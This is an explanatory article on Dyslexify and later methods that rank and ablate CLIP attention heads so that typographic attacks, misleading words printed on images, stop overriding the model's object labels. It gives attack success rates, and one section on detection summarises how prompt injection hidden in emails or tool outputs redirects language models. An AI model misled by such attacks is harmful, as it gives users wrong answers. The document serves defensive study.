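# Greedy Ablation of Attention Heads to Remove a Vulnerability Within an Accuracy Budget

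## Attention heads, circuits and the weakness to be removed

Greedy ablation of attention heads reduces a specific weakness in a trained neural network without retraining it. An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models and many image models. Ablation means switching a head off. The method ranks the heads by how likely they are to cause the weakness, then switches them off one by one until accuracy on ordinary inputs has fallen by an amount the user chose beforehand, called the accuracy budget. It is greedy because it judges each step by its immediate effect and never revises an earlier one. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, applied the method to CLIP, an image-recognition model from OpenAI that can easily be misled by words written in a picture.

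### How a vision transformer processes an image

Researchers designed the transformer to process text as a sequence of words or word fragments. To use it on images, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into square patches and treated the patches as the sequence. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches P pixels wide, yields N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear projection turns each patch into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version, ViT-Base or ViT-B), and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the image.

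The sequence also contains one extra position, the cls token (short for "class token"), which corresponds to no part of the image. It starts as the same learned vector for every image, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in ViT-B. Each layer has an attention block, which contains twelve heads, followed by an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network that processes every position separately). Each block adds its output to the vector already at that position instead of overwriting it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and a later layer can use an earlier layer's output only by reading it from the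 stream.

Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. For each destination position i, a head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every position j in the sequence. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The head then multiplies the vector xⱼ at each position by a learned matrix W and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

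The attention weights determine where the information comes from, and W determines what the head extracts and in what form it arrives. The destination that matters here is the cls token, which holds the image's summary. If a head's weights for the cls token fall mainly on patches that show a printed word, then what the head adds to the summary comes mainly from that word.

Heads in the same layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so deleting one head leaves the others in that layer unchanged, though it changes the input to later layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this additive structure to write CLIP's summary of an image as a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP blocks. They found that most of the direct contribution comes from the last four attention layers,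 where some heads had recognisable specialities. The phrases that best matched the output of one head in ViT-L, the next larger model, were "A photo with the letter V" and others like it. Although the sum leaves out the effects each component has through later components, these findings make it plausible that a narrow behaviour might depend on a few heads.

### How CLIP classifies an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with a piece of text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors in the same space. It compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths and equals 1 when they point the same way. For each batch of N image–text pairs, training raises the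 similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Training used very large batches of 32,768 pairs.

A user can turn the trained model into a classifier without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user lists the possible labels and puts each into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder converts the sentences to vectors, and the image encoder does the same for the picture. The prediction is the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Switching from dog breeds to aircraft requires only a new list. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This matched an earlier network trained on 1.28 million ImageNet examples, although CLIP had trained on none of them.

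In the versions of CLIP built on a vision transformer, the image's vector is a linear projection of the final state of the cls token, so all the information the classifier receives about the picture passes through that token. A head that copies the meaning of a printed word into the cls token will therefore tend to move the image's vector towards the label for that word, regardless of what else is in the picture.

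### Typographic attacks

A typographic attack exploits this by writing a misleading word in an image so that the model names the word instead of the object. These attacks were discovered in the first months of CLIP's existence. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read. When it became clear that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford suggested such attacks as a research direction, and Chelsea Voss ran the tests that confirmed them. Goh, Olah and colleagues published the results in March 2021 in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

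CLIP has a class of neurons that respond to the same concept in several forms. One such neuron responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the word "spider". Because of these neurons, a written word influences CLIP's answer in much the same way as the thing it names.

Text printed over an image can drastically change how CLIP classifies it. In one example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, CLIP's top label for a photograph of a chihuahua is "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With the word "pizza" printed over the photograph eight times, "pizza" gets 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a range of words. Their most successful attack changed the top label to the attacker's choice 97% of the time while altering only about 7% of the pixels. This is a best case, because they had searched for words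 that worked well. "Shark" succeeded on 62% of images, and "meow", meant to produce "Siamese cat", on 47%. An attacker can also use just pen and paper, since OpenAI noted in its announcement of the work that photographs of handwritten text could often fool the model.

The model in those experiments had a convolutional image encoder, an older design than the vision transformer, but vision transformers have the same weakness. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five CLIP vision transformers of different sizes on four collections of attacked images. The unmodified encoders answered with the written word 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. Larger models were not reliably safer. The problem also extends beyond image classification, because many systems that combine vision and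 language use a CLIP encoder as their first stage.

### Ablation, circuits and the two accuracies

In its simplest form, and the one that Hufe and colleagues use, ablating a head means setting its contribution to the cls token to zero. If C is the set of ablated heads, the attention step in each layer becomes:

new cls state = old cls state + sum of the outputs of all heads in that layer that are not in C

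The ablated heads still write to the patch positions, and no weight in the network changes. This narrow intervention suits zero-shot classification, where only the cls token reaches the output. One can also replace a head's output with something other than zero, such as its average over many images.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. In much of the literature, a circuit can include MLP blocks, single neurons or the connections between components. Hufe and colleagues include only attention heads, because attention blocks appeared to add information about the written word to the cls token, while MLP blocks tended to remove it. They define a circuit as a subset C of the model's heads and look for the one that carries typographic information.

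Judging a candidate set requires measuring both clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images for which the model gives the correct object label, and attacked accuracy, the same share for attacked images. Hufe and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and made a second version by adding the name of a wrong class to every image at a random location. The unmodified ViT-B scored 74.36% on the clean images and 46.94% on the attacked ones. The gap of about 27 percentage points is a rough measure of how much accuracy a perfect defence could recover.

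Attacked accuracy counts only answers that name the object, so it can be lower than the attack's failure rate, because a model can give an answer that is neither the object nor the written word. On RTA-100, a collection of images with handwritten notes, Liu and colleagues found that the unmodified ViT-B named the object 56.3% of the time and the word 30.8% of the time. The remaining 13% or so of answers were wrong in some other way. A defence that only changed the model's answer from the written word "pizza" to an equally wrong "teapot" would defeat the attacker without helping the user, and it would not raise attacked accuracy.

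### Two statements of the task

The aim is to find a set of heads whose removal makes the model much harder to mislead but barely worse at its ordinary task. There are at least two ways to make this precise, and they can give different answers. Let A(C) and T(C) denote clean and attacked accuracy after the heads in set C are ablated, so that A(∅) is the clean accuracy of the unmodified model.

Liu and colleagues ask for the smallest set that meets two targets. They state the targets in terms of a general loss. If the loss is classification error, which they offer as an example, the problem reads:

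minimise |C| subject to 1 − T(C) < r and 1 − A(C) < b

Here |C| is the number of components in the set, r is the largest acceptable error rate on attacked images, and b is the largest acceptable error rate on clean ones. Their formula is broader than this notation suggests, because C may contain any modules, including MLP blocks and whole layers, and the intervention need not be ablation.

The alternative is to fix only the price and then buy as much robustness as possible:

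maximise T(C) subject to A(∅) − A(C) < ε

The accuracy budget ε is the largest fall in clean accuracy that the user will tolerate. Hufe and colleagues describe a procedure rather than an optimisation problem, but this second statement is closer to what Dyslexify does. It adds a head to the ablated set if doing so raises attacked accuracy, and stops when the fall in clean accuracy would reach ε, which they set at one percentage point.

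An invented example shows how the two can diverge. Suppose that the following sets are the only ones worth considering:

| Heads ablated | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75.0% | 47% |
| a | 74.8% | 60% |
| a, b | 74.2% | 66% |
| a, b, c | 73.5% | 70% |

Under the first statement, a user who requires attacked accuracy above 58% and clean accuracy above 74% should ablate only head a. Under the second, with a budget of one point, the user should ablate both a and b, because this adds robustness and stays within the budget. If the user requires attacked accuracy above 68%, the first problem has no solution. The second always has one, because ablating no heads leaves clean accuracy unchanged and so stays within any positive budget.

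The two statements also treat clean accuracy differently. Liu and colleagues cap the error itself, whereas the budget ε caps the change from the original model. A 30% cap on clean error would let ViT-B fall from 74.36% to just above 70%, but would let the largest model that Hufe and colleagues tested fall from 85.06% to the same level, a loss of about 15 points. A one-point budget would let either model lose at most one point. Setting b = 1 − A(∅) + ε makes the two clean conditions identical, but the objectives still differ. Only the first statement rewards small sets, so a solution to the second may include heads that contribute little or nothing to the defence.

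### The number of possible head sets

Neither problem can be solved by testing every subset of heads, because there are too many. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* gives ViT-B twelve layers of twelve heads, or 144 in total. Each head is either on or off, so there are 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, about 2.2 × 10⁴³. A machine that evaluated a billion of them every second would need roughly 7 × 10²⁶ years. Even if the answer were known to contain exactly eight heads, there would be about 3.8 trillion subsets to test, and each test means running the model on a whole set of images.

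Larger encoders make matters worse. ViT-L has 24 layers of sixteen heads, or 384. (Hufe and colleagues list 288 for their ViT-L, the number that twelve heads per layer would give. This looks like an undercount, as Gandelsman and colleagues report 64 heads in the last four layers alone.)

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies the size of the search space as the main obstacle to finding circuits automatically, because any subnetwork of a model could be the right one. Practical methods therefore examine only a tiny fraction of the subnetworks. A search that orders the heads of ViT-B and tries each one once needs at most 144 evaluations of an ablated model on each set of images, but the quality of the set of heads it finds depends heavily on the order.

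## Ranking the heads by suspicion

The ranking determines which heads the search tries first, and so which ones use up the accuracy budget. Dyslexify ranks heads by how much of their attention falls on text. This score takes little compute, but it doesn't measure what the heads pass on. Two newer scores are designed to account for that.

### Why the candidates are attention heads

Only attention heads move information between positions, so information about a printed word can reach the cls token only through them. This makes heads the natural candidates, but it doesn't show where in the network the transfer happens or whether MLP blocks also play a part.

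Hufe and colleagues investigated this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors to find out what information can easily be read from them. The probe computes w · h + b, where h is the cls token's vector at a given layer. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, while the network stays fixed. Hufe and colleagues trained two probes at every layer of five CLIP encoders, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG, using the attacked version of ImageNet-100. One probe predicted the object and the other the written word.

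The probes for the written word did badly in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the final layer of every model. The probes for the object improved gradually. The abrupt rise suggests that a limited number of components add the information about the word, which must be true for a method that removes only a few heads to work.

Probe accuracy on both tasks consistently rose after attention blocks and tended to fall after MLP blocks. Hufe and colleagues also counted how many independent directions they needed to account for 95% of the variation in the cls token's vector in ViT-B. This count also tended to rise after attention blocks and fall after MLP blocks, most clearly in layers 3 to 7. Near the end of the network, however, the MLP blocks in layers 9 and 11 raised the count, and the attention block in layer 11 sharply reduced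 it.

These results make it reasonable to leave out the MLP blocks, but do not show that the blocks are harmless. A linear probe detects only information that a weighted sum can extract, so it cannot distinguish an MLP block that re-encoded the word from one that removed it. An MLP block could also strengthen the word's influence on the answer once a head has delivered it.

### The Typographic Attention Score

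Hufe and colleagues adapted their score from a method for protecting language models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as an email. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that during such an attack the attention of certain heads shifts from the user's instruction to the attacker's. For each head, they added up the attention that the last token of the prompt (the last word or word fragment) gives to the user's instruction. They then kept the heads for which

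(μₙ − kσₙ) − (μₐ + kσₐ) > 0

where μₙ and σₙ are the mean and standard deviation of that sum over normal prompts, and μₐ and σₐ are the same for attacked prompts. A larger k demands a clearer separation between the two. Thirty sentences generated by GPT-4, with and without a simple attack added, were enough to choose the heads.

On Llama 3 8B, setting k to 4 kept only 0.3% of the heads. Averaging the attention to the instruction over these heads detected attacks with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 when Hung and colleagues averaged over all heads. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

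Dyslexify's Typographic Attention Score applies the same idea to the attention that the cls token gives to printed text:

T = Σₓ [ Σₜ m(t) Aₜ(x) / Σₜ Aₜ(x) ]

Here Aₜ(x) is the head's attention weight from the cls token to patch t in image x, and m(t) is 1 if the patch contains text and 0 otherwise. The sums over t cover only the patches, not the cls token's attention to itself, so the fraction is the share of the head's patch attention that falls on text. The formula adds up this share over all images. Dividing by the number of images would give an average between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking.

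Suppose an image has only four patches, two of which contain text. The scores of two invented heads would be:

| Attention from the cls token to | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| the cls token itself | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| patch 1 (no text) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| patch 2 (no text) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| patch 3 (text) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| patch 4 (text) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Score** | 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 |

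A head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.5, so head A gives text more than an even share of its attention and head B gives it less. The score does not depend on how much attention the patches get in total. If head A gave 0.90 of its attention to the cls token and divided the other 0.10 among the patches in the same proportions, it would still score 0.875, although less than 9% of its attention would go to the text.

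To measure the score on real models, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from Unsplash that contained very little text. They added text at the bottom centre of each one, in the two lowest rows of patches, so that they knew which patches to count. In ViT-B, most heads did not attend particularly to the text. The few that scored more than two standard deviations above the mean were all in the second half of the network. The probe's accuracy for the written word began to climb steeply only after the layers containing these heads. High scores and rising probe accuracy also occurred together in the other four models.

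Because the text is always in the same place, a head that attended to the bottom of every picture would also get a high score. Scoring the same photographs without the text would distinguish such a head from one that responds to text. Other evidence suggests that the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6, does respond to text. Hufe and colleagues wrote words at random locations on ImageNet-100 images and found that the head's total attention to the patches distinguished these attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Some clean images also drew unusually high attention, and these contained incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags. When there is no text, the head attends more to the cls token. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the cls token then works as an attention sink, a position that absorbs attention when a head has little to contribute.

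A ranking that works on one kind of input may not work on another. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) retested Attention Tracker on five language models in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. They note that Attention Tracker's public code divides the attention on the instruction by the attention on the instruction and the data together, which is the same kind of ratio as Dyslexify's score. With heads chosen on the original synthetic sentences, the average AUROC was 0.97 on a collection of short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark where AI agents encounter injected instructions inside long outputs from software tools.

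Choosing the heads on AgentDojo raised the figure only to 0.62. Part of the problem may be that the selection rule keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls during an attack, whereas in one of the models this attention rose for about 42% of heads on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo test had just 51 samples, and detecting an attack is a different task from choosing heads to ablate. Even so, it would be sensible to measure Dyslexify's score on images similar to those the model will see in use.

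### Attention weights and what a head passes on

A more basic objection is that attention weights show where a head gets its information but not what it passes on. The Typographic Attention Score uses only the weights aⱼ and ignores the vectors W xⱼ that they multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) raises this problem for transformers in general and proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖aⱼ W xⱼ‖. The two measures can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose the vectors W xⱼ at the text patches have length 0.1 in head A and 3 in head B. Head A can then add at most 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 from the text, while head B can add up to 0.20 × 3 = 0.60, even though head A's attention score is 3.5 times as high.

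Length alone can also mislead, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore measures how far each weighted vector points in the direction of the output it helps to form, with a negative value if it points the other way. To make heads comparable, it measures this against the combined output of all heads in the layer. For CLIP, one could also use the decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) writes this decomposition with a separate term for what each patch contributes through each head, so adding up the terms for the text patches would give a head's direct contribution from text.

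None of these measures identifies what kind of information a head takes from a patch. A patch that shows part of the word "pizza" may also show the colour and texture of the paper. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Dyslexify in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They argue that a text patch can receive a lot of attention from a head even when the information the head passes on has nothing to do with letters.

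The objection applies more to the ranking than to the heads that Dyslexify selects, because the search tests whether each candidate raises attacked accuracy before adding it. Hufe and colleagues also directly shifted the selected heads' attention from the patches to the cls token. This made attacks less effective, so as a group these heads carry information about the word. But a poor ranking could still place useful heads so low that the search stops before reaching them.

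### Two scores based on the content of a head's output

In their November 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues describe the content of a head's output with a sparse dictionary. This small network rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features, called latents, from a large set. Ideally, each latent corresponds to something recognisable, such as ducks or printed letters.

In ViT-B, each head produces a vector of 64 numbers before the attention block combines the heads. Liu and colleagues gave each head sixteen times as many latents, or 1,024. Each latent has a learned direction w and becomes active when the head's vector points strongly in that direction. The dictionary keeps the 128 most active latents in the layer and uses them to predict what the whole attention block will add to the residual stream. Training reduces the prediction error and needs images but no labels. Each latent reads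 from only one head, so any score for the latent also counts towards that head.

Liu and colleagues built dictionaries for the last fifth of each model's layers and selected heads only from those layers. In ViT-B, this excludes layer 6, which contains the head that Dyslexify ranks first. The two methods differ in where they search as well as how they rank the heads.

**The normalised Text Attribution Score** measures whether a latent gets its support from text or from the rest of the picture. Let vⱼ be the vector that the head takes from position j, and let gⱼ = vⱼ · w be how well it matches the latent's direction. The head's total contribution to the latent is then b = Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ. The network computes the attention weights aⱼ from raw scores sⱼ with the softmax function, which keeps their sum at 1. Raising one raw score therefore lowers all the other weights:

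∂aₖ/∂sⱼ = aₖ(1 − aₖ) if k = j, and −aₖaⱼ otherwise

Substituting this into the derivative of b gives the formula that Liu and colleagues use:

∂b/∂sⱼ = aⱼ (gⱼ − b)

The result is positive when position j supports the latent more than the head's weighted average does. Liu and colleagues set negative values to zero and average what remains over the text patches (G_text) and over the other patches (G_other). The score is

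G_text / (G_text + G_other)

and a head's score is the mean over its latents and over the images.

Head A from the earlier example shows how this differs from an attention score. Suppose one of its latents detects letters, with g = 1 at both text patches and 0 elsewhere. Then b = 0.70, and the gradients at the text patches are 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 and 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. All the other gradients are negative, so the latent scores 1. Suppose another latent detects fur, with g = 1 at the two patches without text and 0 elsewhere. Then b = 0.10, and the gradients at those two patches are 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The gradients at the text patches are negative, so this latent scores 0. If all of head A's latents were like the second, the head would pass on information about fur and none about letters, but its Typographic Attention Score would still be 0.875.

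The images for this score also differ from those for Dyslexify. Liu and colleagues shrink each picture by a fifth in one dimension and print a word in the empty strip this leaves. The strip can be at the top, bottom, left or right, so a head cannot get a high score just by attending to the bottom of the picture.

**The Clarity Score** needs no added text at all. It comes from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), a method for analysing the components of a network, and Liu and colleagues put it to a new use. They collect the N images that activate a latent most strongly, convert each to a CLIP vector eᵢ, and take the average similarity over all pairs:

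Clarity = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Images that activate a latent for ducks all show ducks, so their vectors are close together and the latent's Clarity Score is high. A latent for printed letters responds to product labels, book covers and watermarks on otherwise unrelated pictures, so its score is low. In ViT-B, one latent that responded to text had a Clarity Score of 0.23 and a Text Attribution Score of 0.92. A latent for a type of object in another head of the same layer scored 0.70 and 0.07 respectively. Heads whose latents have a low average Clarity Score are suspicious, and Liu and colleagues select those whose average is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

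### Random directions instead of dictionaries

Four months earlier, in July 2026, Liu and colleagues used a version of the Text Attribution Score that required no training. It has the same gradient formula, but the direction w is random instead of learned. For each head, they drew 16 random directions per dimension of the head's vector, which again makes 1,024 in ViT-B.

Their justification is that with enough random directions, at least one is likely to match the direction that represents text. If a single direction succeeds with probability p, the number K needed to succeed at least once with probability P is

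K ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

If p is 1%, for example, 459 directions give a 99% chance. Other features in the head's vectors interfere with the match and lower p. Liu and colleagues argue that this interference is much weaker within one head than in the residual stream, which mixes the features from all heads.

However, this argument supports looking for the best direction, whereas the head's score is the mean over all of them. Averaging brings out something different. For a random direction drawn from the normal distribution that they use, the expected positive part of the gradient at position j is proportional to

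aⱼ ‖vⱼ − o‖

where o = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ is the head's output. Because the score is a ratio, this does not carry over exactly, but with many directions the score should mostly reflect the attention on a patch multiplied by how much the patch's vector differs from the head's average. That is an improvement on attention alone, since it takes account of the vectors, and it is similar in spirit to the length-based measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. But it does not single out text as the content.

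The calculation uses 1,280 images and took 7.5 seconds for ViT-B and 45.7 seconds for ViT-bigG on one A100 graphics processor. Across four sets of random directions, the accuracy of the defended ViT-B stayed the same to one decimal place, and the accuracy of the larger models usually varied only slightly.

### How well the rankings match measured effects

The obvious way to check a ranking is to compare it with each head's individual effect. In November, Liu and colleagues suppressed the heads in the late layers one at a time and measured how much attacked accuracy recovered. This measurement is close to the single-head effect from ablation, but they usually suppress a head by moving all its attention from the patches to the cls token instead of setting its output to zero.

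They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Besides their own two scores, they tested a plain gradient ratio that ranks heads without a dictionary. They also tested both scores with an ordinary dictionary, whose latents can read from all the heads in a layer.

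| Ranking | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score, one dictionary per head | 0.712 | 0.404 |
| Plain gradient ratio, no dictionary | 0.654 | 0.403 |
| Text Attribution Score, shared dictionary | 0.576 | 0.340 |
| Text Attribution Score, one dictionary per head | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Clarity Score, shared dictionary | 0.494 | 0.116 |

(The number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels.)

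The Clarity Score comes first on both models, but on ViT-H/14 its lead over the plain gradient ratio is negligible. The dictionaries seem to add nothing to the Text Attribution Score, because the simpler ratio does at least as well. Separate dictionaries for each head matter only for the Clarity Score, which gets much worse without them. Small gaps on ViT-B/16 may be due to chance, since the last fifth of that model contains only two or three layers, or 24 to 36 heads.

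All the rankings are much weaker on the larger model, ViT-H/14. The top quarter of heads by Clarity Score included 83% of the top quarter by measured effect on ViT-B/16, but only 46% on ViT-H/14. A random ranking would include 25% on average. More data would probably not help much on ViT-H/14. Increasing the number of images from 1,000 to 50,000 raised the correlation from 0.553 to 0.712 on ViT-B/16, but only from 0.374 to 0.404 on ViT-H/14.

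The table has no entry for the Typographic Attention Score because neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report one. Liu and colleagues call Dyslexify's ranking noisy, but they did not include it in this comparison. They compare how much accuracy each complete method recovers, but those results also depend on how each method selects and suppresses heads. It is therefore unknown whether attention alone ranks the heads worse than the newer scores do. Single-head effects are also an imperfect standard, because heads can compensate for one another. An alternative is to ablate many different groups of heads and fit the scores to the results by regression.

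Liu and colleagues found that the Clarity Score becomes less reliable when the images used for scoring contain added text. With 2,500 images and no added text, the score's correlation with measured effects was 0.611 on ViT-B/16 and 0.280 on ViT-H/14. When they added words from a set of only five, the correlations fell to 0.166 and 0.000. The images that activated a text latent now often showed the same word, and CLIP gives such images similar vectors whatever else they contain, so the latents for text looked as coherent as those for objects. The score failed because it relies on CLIP, which has the weakness that the score is supposed to locate. When Liu and colleagues compared the same images using DINOv2, an image model trained without language, the correlations were 0.592 and 0.284.

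Liu and colleagues also tested what the Text Attribution Score responds to by changing the contents of the strip at the edge of each picture. Scrambled letter shapes gave a similar ranking of heads to real words, with a rank correlation of 0.978 on ViT-B/16 and 0.794 on ViT-H/14. The scrambled shapes also predicted the measured effects slightly better than real words did, at 0.622 and 0.385 compared with 0.569 and 0.350. The score evidently picks out heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it means anything, so a defender does not need to guess which words an attacker will use.

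When the strips contained no writing, the score's correlation with measured effects fell to 0.175 or less on ViT-H/14, as it should if the score depends on text. But on ViT-B/16, a solid or blank strip still gave a correlation of about 0.55, almost as high as real words. Much of the score's apparent success on the smaller model may therefore come from heads that respond to any kind of border. Dyslexify's ranking could have a similar problem, since Hufe and colleagues measured it with text along the bottom edge of every picture.

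## The search loop, step by step

Dyslexify goes down the ranked list of heads once, ablating or keeping each head depending on how the partly ablated model performs on clean and attacked images.

### The algorithm

The search takes the ranked list, a set of clean images, a set of attacked images, the accuracy budget ε and a number k that limits how many heads in a row it may skip. Both image sets need correct object labels because the search measures accuracy on them. In their main experiments, Hufe and colleagues used the ImageNet-100 training images and attacked versions of them, with ε set to 0.01 (one percentage point) and k set to 10.

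The search starts with an empty set C of ablated heads and a skip counter s at zero. For each head h on the list, it ablates h together with the heads already in C and computes two changes. With A for clean accuracy and T for attacked accuracy, as before, these are:

clean loss = A(∅) − A(C ∪ {h})

attack gain = T(C ∪ {h}) − T(C)

It then applies three rules in order:

1. If the attack gain is zero or negative, skip h and add 1 to s. If s has reached k, end the search. Otherwise go on to the next head.
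2. If the attack gain is positive but the clean loss is ε or more, end the search without adding h.
3. Otherwise add h to C, reset s to zero and go on to the next head.

When the search ends or the list runs out, C is the set of heads to ablate.

The search measures the clean loss and the attack gain from different starting points. The clean loss compares the ablated model with the original one, so it covers all the heads ablated so far. If the search compared each head only with the current set, each removal could lower clean accuracy by just under a point, and the eight heads selected in ViT-B could have lowered it by nearly eight points in total. Measuring from the original also means that a head whose removal raises clean accuracy leaves more of the budget for later heads. The search measures the attack gain from the current set because the gain is meant to measure what h adds to the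 heads already chosen.

A head passes the first rule if its attack gain is positive, however small. ImageNet-100 has 1,000 images in each class, or about 100,000 in total, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, which is enough to pass. If the head also fits the budget, it enters the set and resets the skip counter.

The search checks the attack gain first, so it skips a head whose removal doesn't improve robustness, even if the removal badly damages clean accuracy. The search ends if removing a head improves robustness but damages clean accuracy that much.

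The skip limit is meant to end the search when the ranking has run out of useful heads. Hufe and colleagues' text ends the search after more than k = 10 consecutive skips, which would be the eleventh, but their pseudocode ends it at the tenth. Under the pseudocode, at most nine skips can precede each selected head and at most ten can follow the last one, so the search on ViT-B, which selected eight heads, tested at most 90 of the 144.

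### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The unmodified model has a clean accuracy of 75.0% and an attacked accuracy of 47.0%. The budget is one percentage point, and the ranking lists five heads in order from A to E.

| Head | Heads ablated in the test | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Clean loss | Attack gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 74.9% | 53.0% | 0.1 | 6.0 | add |
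| B | A, B | not needed | 52.8% | not needed | −0.2 | skip |
| C | A, C | 74.6% | 58.0% | 0.4 | 5.0 | add |
| D | A, C, D | 73.8% | 60.0% | 1.2 | 2.0 | end the search |
| E | A, C, E | 74.5% | 61.0% | 0.5 | 3.0 | never tested |

The search returns heads A and C, with a clean accuracy of 74.6% and an attacked accuracy of 58.0%, having used only 0.4 points of its budget. It ended at D, so it did not add E, which would have raised attacked accuracy by another three points and lowered clean accuracy by another 0.1.

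The search could have skipped D and continued. Stopping there saves time, and heads further down the list are less suspicious, so a small gain from one of them is more likely to be a coincidence. But if removing a head near the top of the list lowers accuracy too much, the search stops before testing any useful heads below it. For a user with enough compute, skipping heads that would exceed the budget seems better. This rule would never select fewer heads than the original, and every set it accepted would still be within the budget.

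The search tested B only in combination with A. Ablating B might help once C is also gone, because heads can compensate for one another, but the search never retests a head it has skipped. It also doesn't check whether A's removal is still necessary after ablating C.

### More thorough searches

A full greedy search tests all the remaining heads at every step and adds the best one, instead of following a fixed order. In the example, it would compare B, D and E after choosing A and C, so D could not prevent it from finding E.

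*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of search on a version of CLIP to create several differently pruned copies, whose answers are combined to better estimate how certain the model is. The search ablates each remaining head in turn, measures a validation score and restores the head. It then permanently ablates the head whose removal left the score highest. The score is accuracy, the ability to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones, or the average of the two.

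Their search ends after a fixed number of heads instead of at an accuracy limit. For CLIP, they removed 24 of the 240 heads in the image and text encoders. One such search takes 240 + 239 + … + 217 = 5,484 evaluations.

A full greedy search against typographic attacks would also need a rule for choosing the best head. It could choose the head with the largest attack gain among those that fit the budget, or the one with the largest gain per point of clean accuracy lost. The ratio makes better use of a tight budget, but it doesn't work for heads whose removal leaves clean accuracy unchanged or raises it. Dyslexify doesn't need such a rule because it never compares two candidates.

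**Backward elimination** starts with many heads ablated and restores them one at a time until the clean loss is within the budget. This can reveal heads that help only in combination, which a search that adds one head at a time may miss. In CLIP, it is more practical to start by ablating a shortlist of the highest-ranked heads than by ablating every head. With every head ablated, no head would write to the cls token, so the model would produce the same vector for every image. Accuracy on 100 equally common classes would be 1%, and restoring any single head would probably change it very little, so the first choices would be close to arbitrary.

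**A floating search** adds heads but can also undo earlier choices. After adding C in the example, it would test removing C without A. If attacked accuracy held up, it would restore A and might recover the 0.1 points of clean accuracy lost by removing A. This check takes fairly little compute because it involves only the heads already selected.

The table compares how many head sets each method would have to test on ViT-L, using the 288 heads that Hufe and colleagues list and the 29 that Dyslexify selected.

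| Method | Head sets tested |
|---|---|
| Score threshold | none to choose the heads, one to check the result |
| Single pass (Dyslexify) | at most 288 |
| Single pass that rechecks earlier choices after each addition | about 700 |
| Backward elimination from the 60 highest-ranked heads | about 1,400 |
| Full greedy search | about 7,900 |
| Backward elimination from all heads | about 41,200 |

Full greedy search would take 288 + 287 + … + 260 = 7,946 tests, plus a final round of 259 to confirm that no remaining head fits the budget. If ViT-L has 384 heads, as its architecture implies, a single pass would take at most 384 tests, and full greedy search would take about 10,700 before the final round. Every test runs the model on both the clean and the attacked images.

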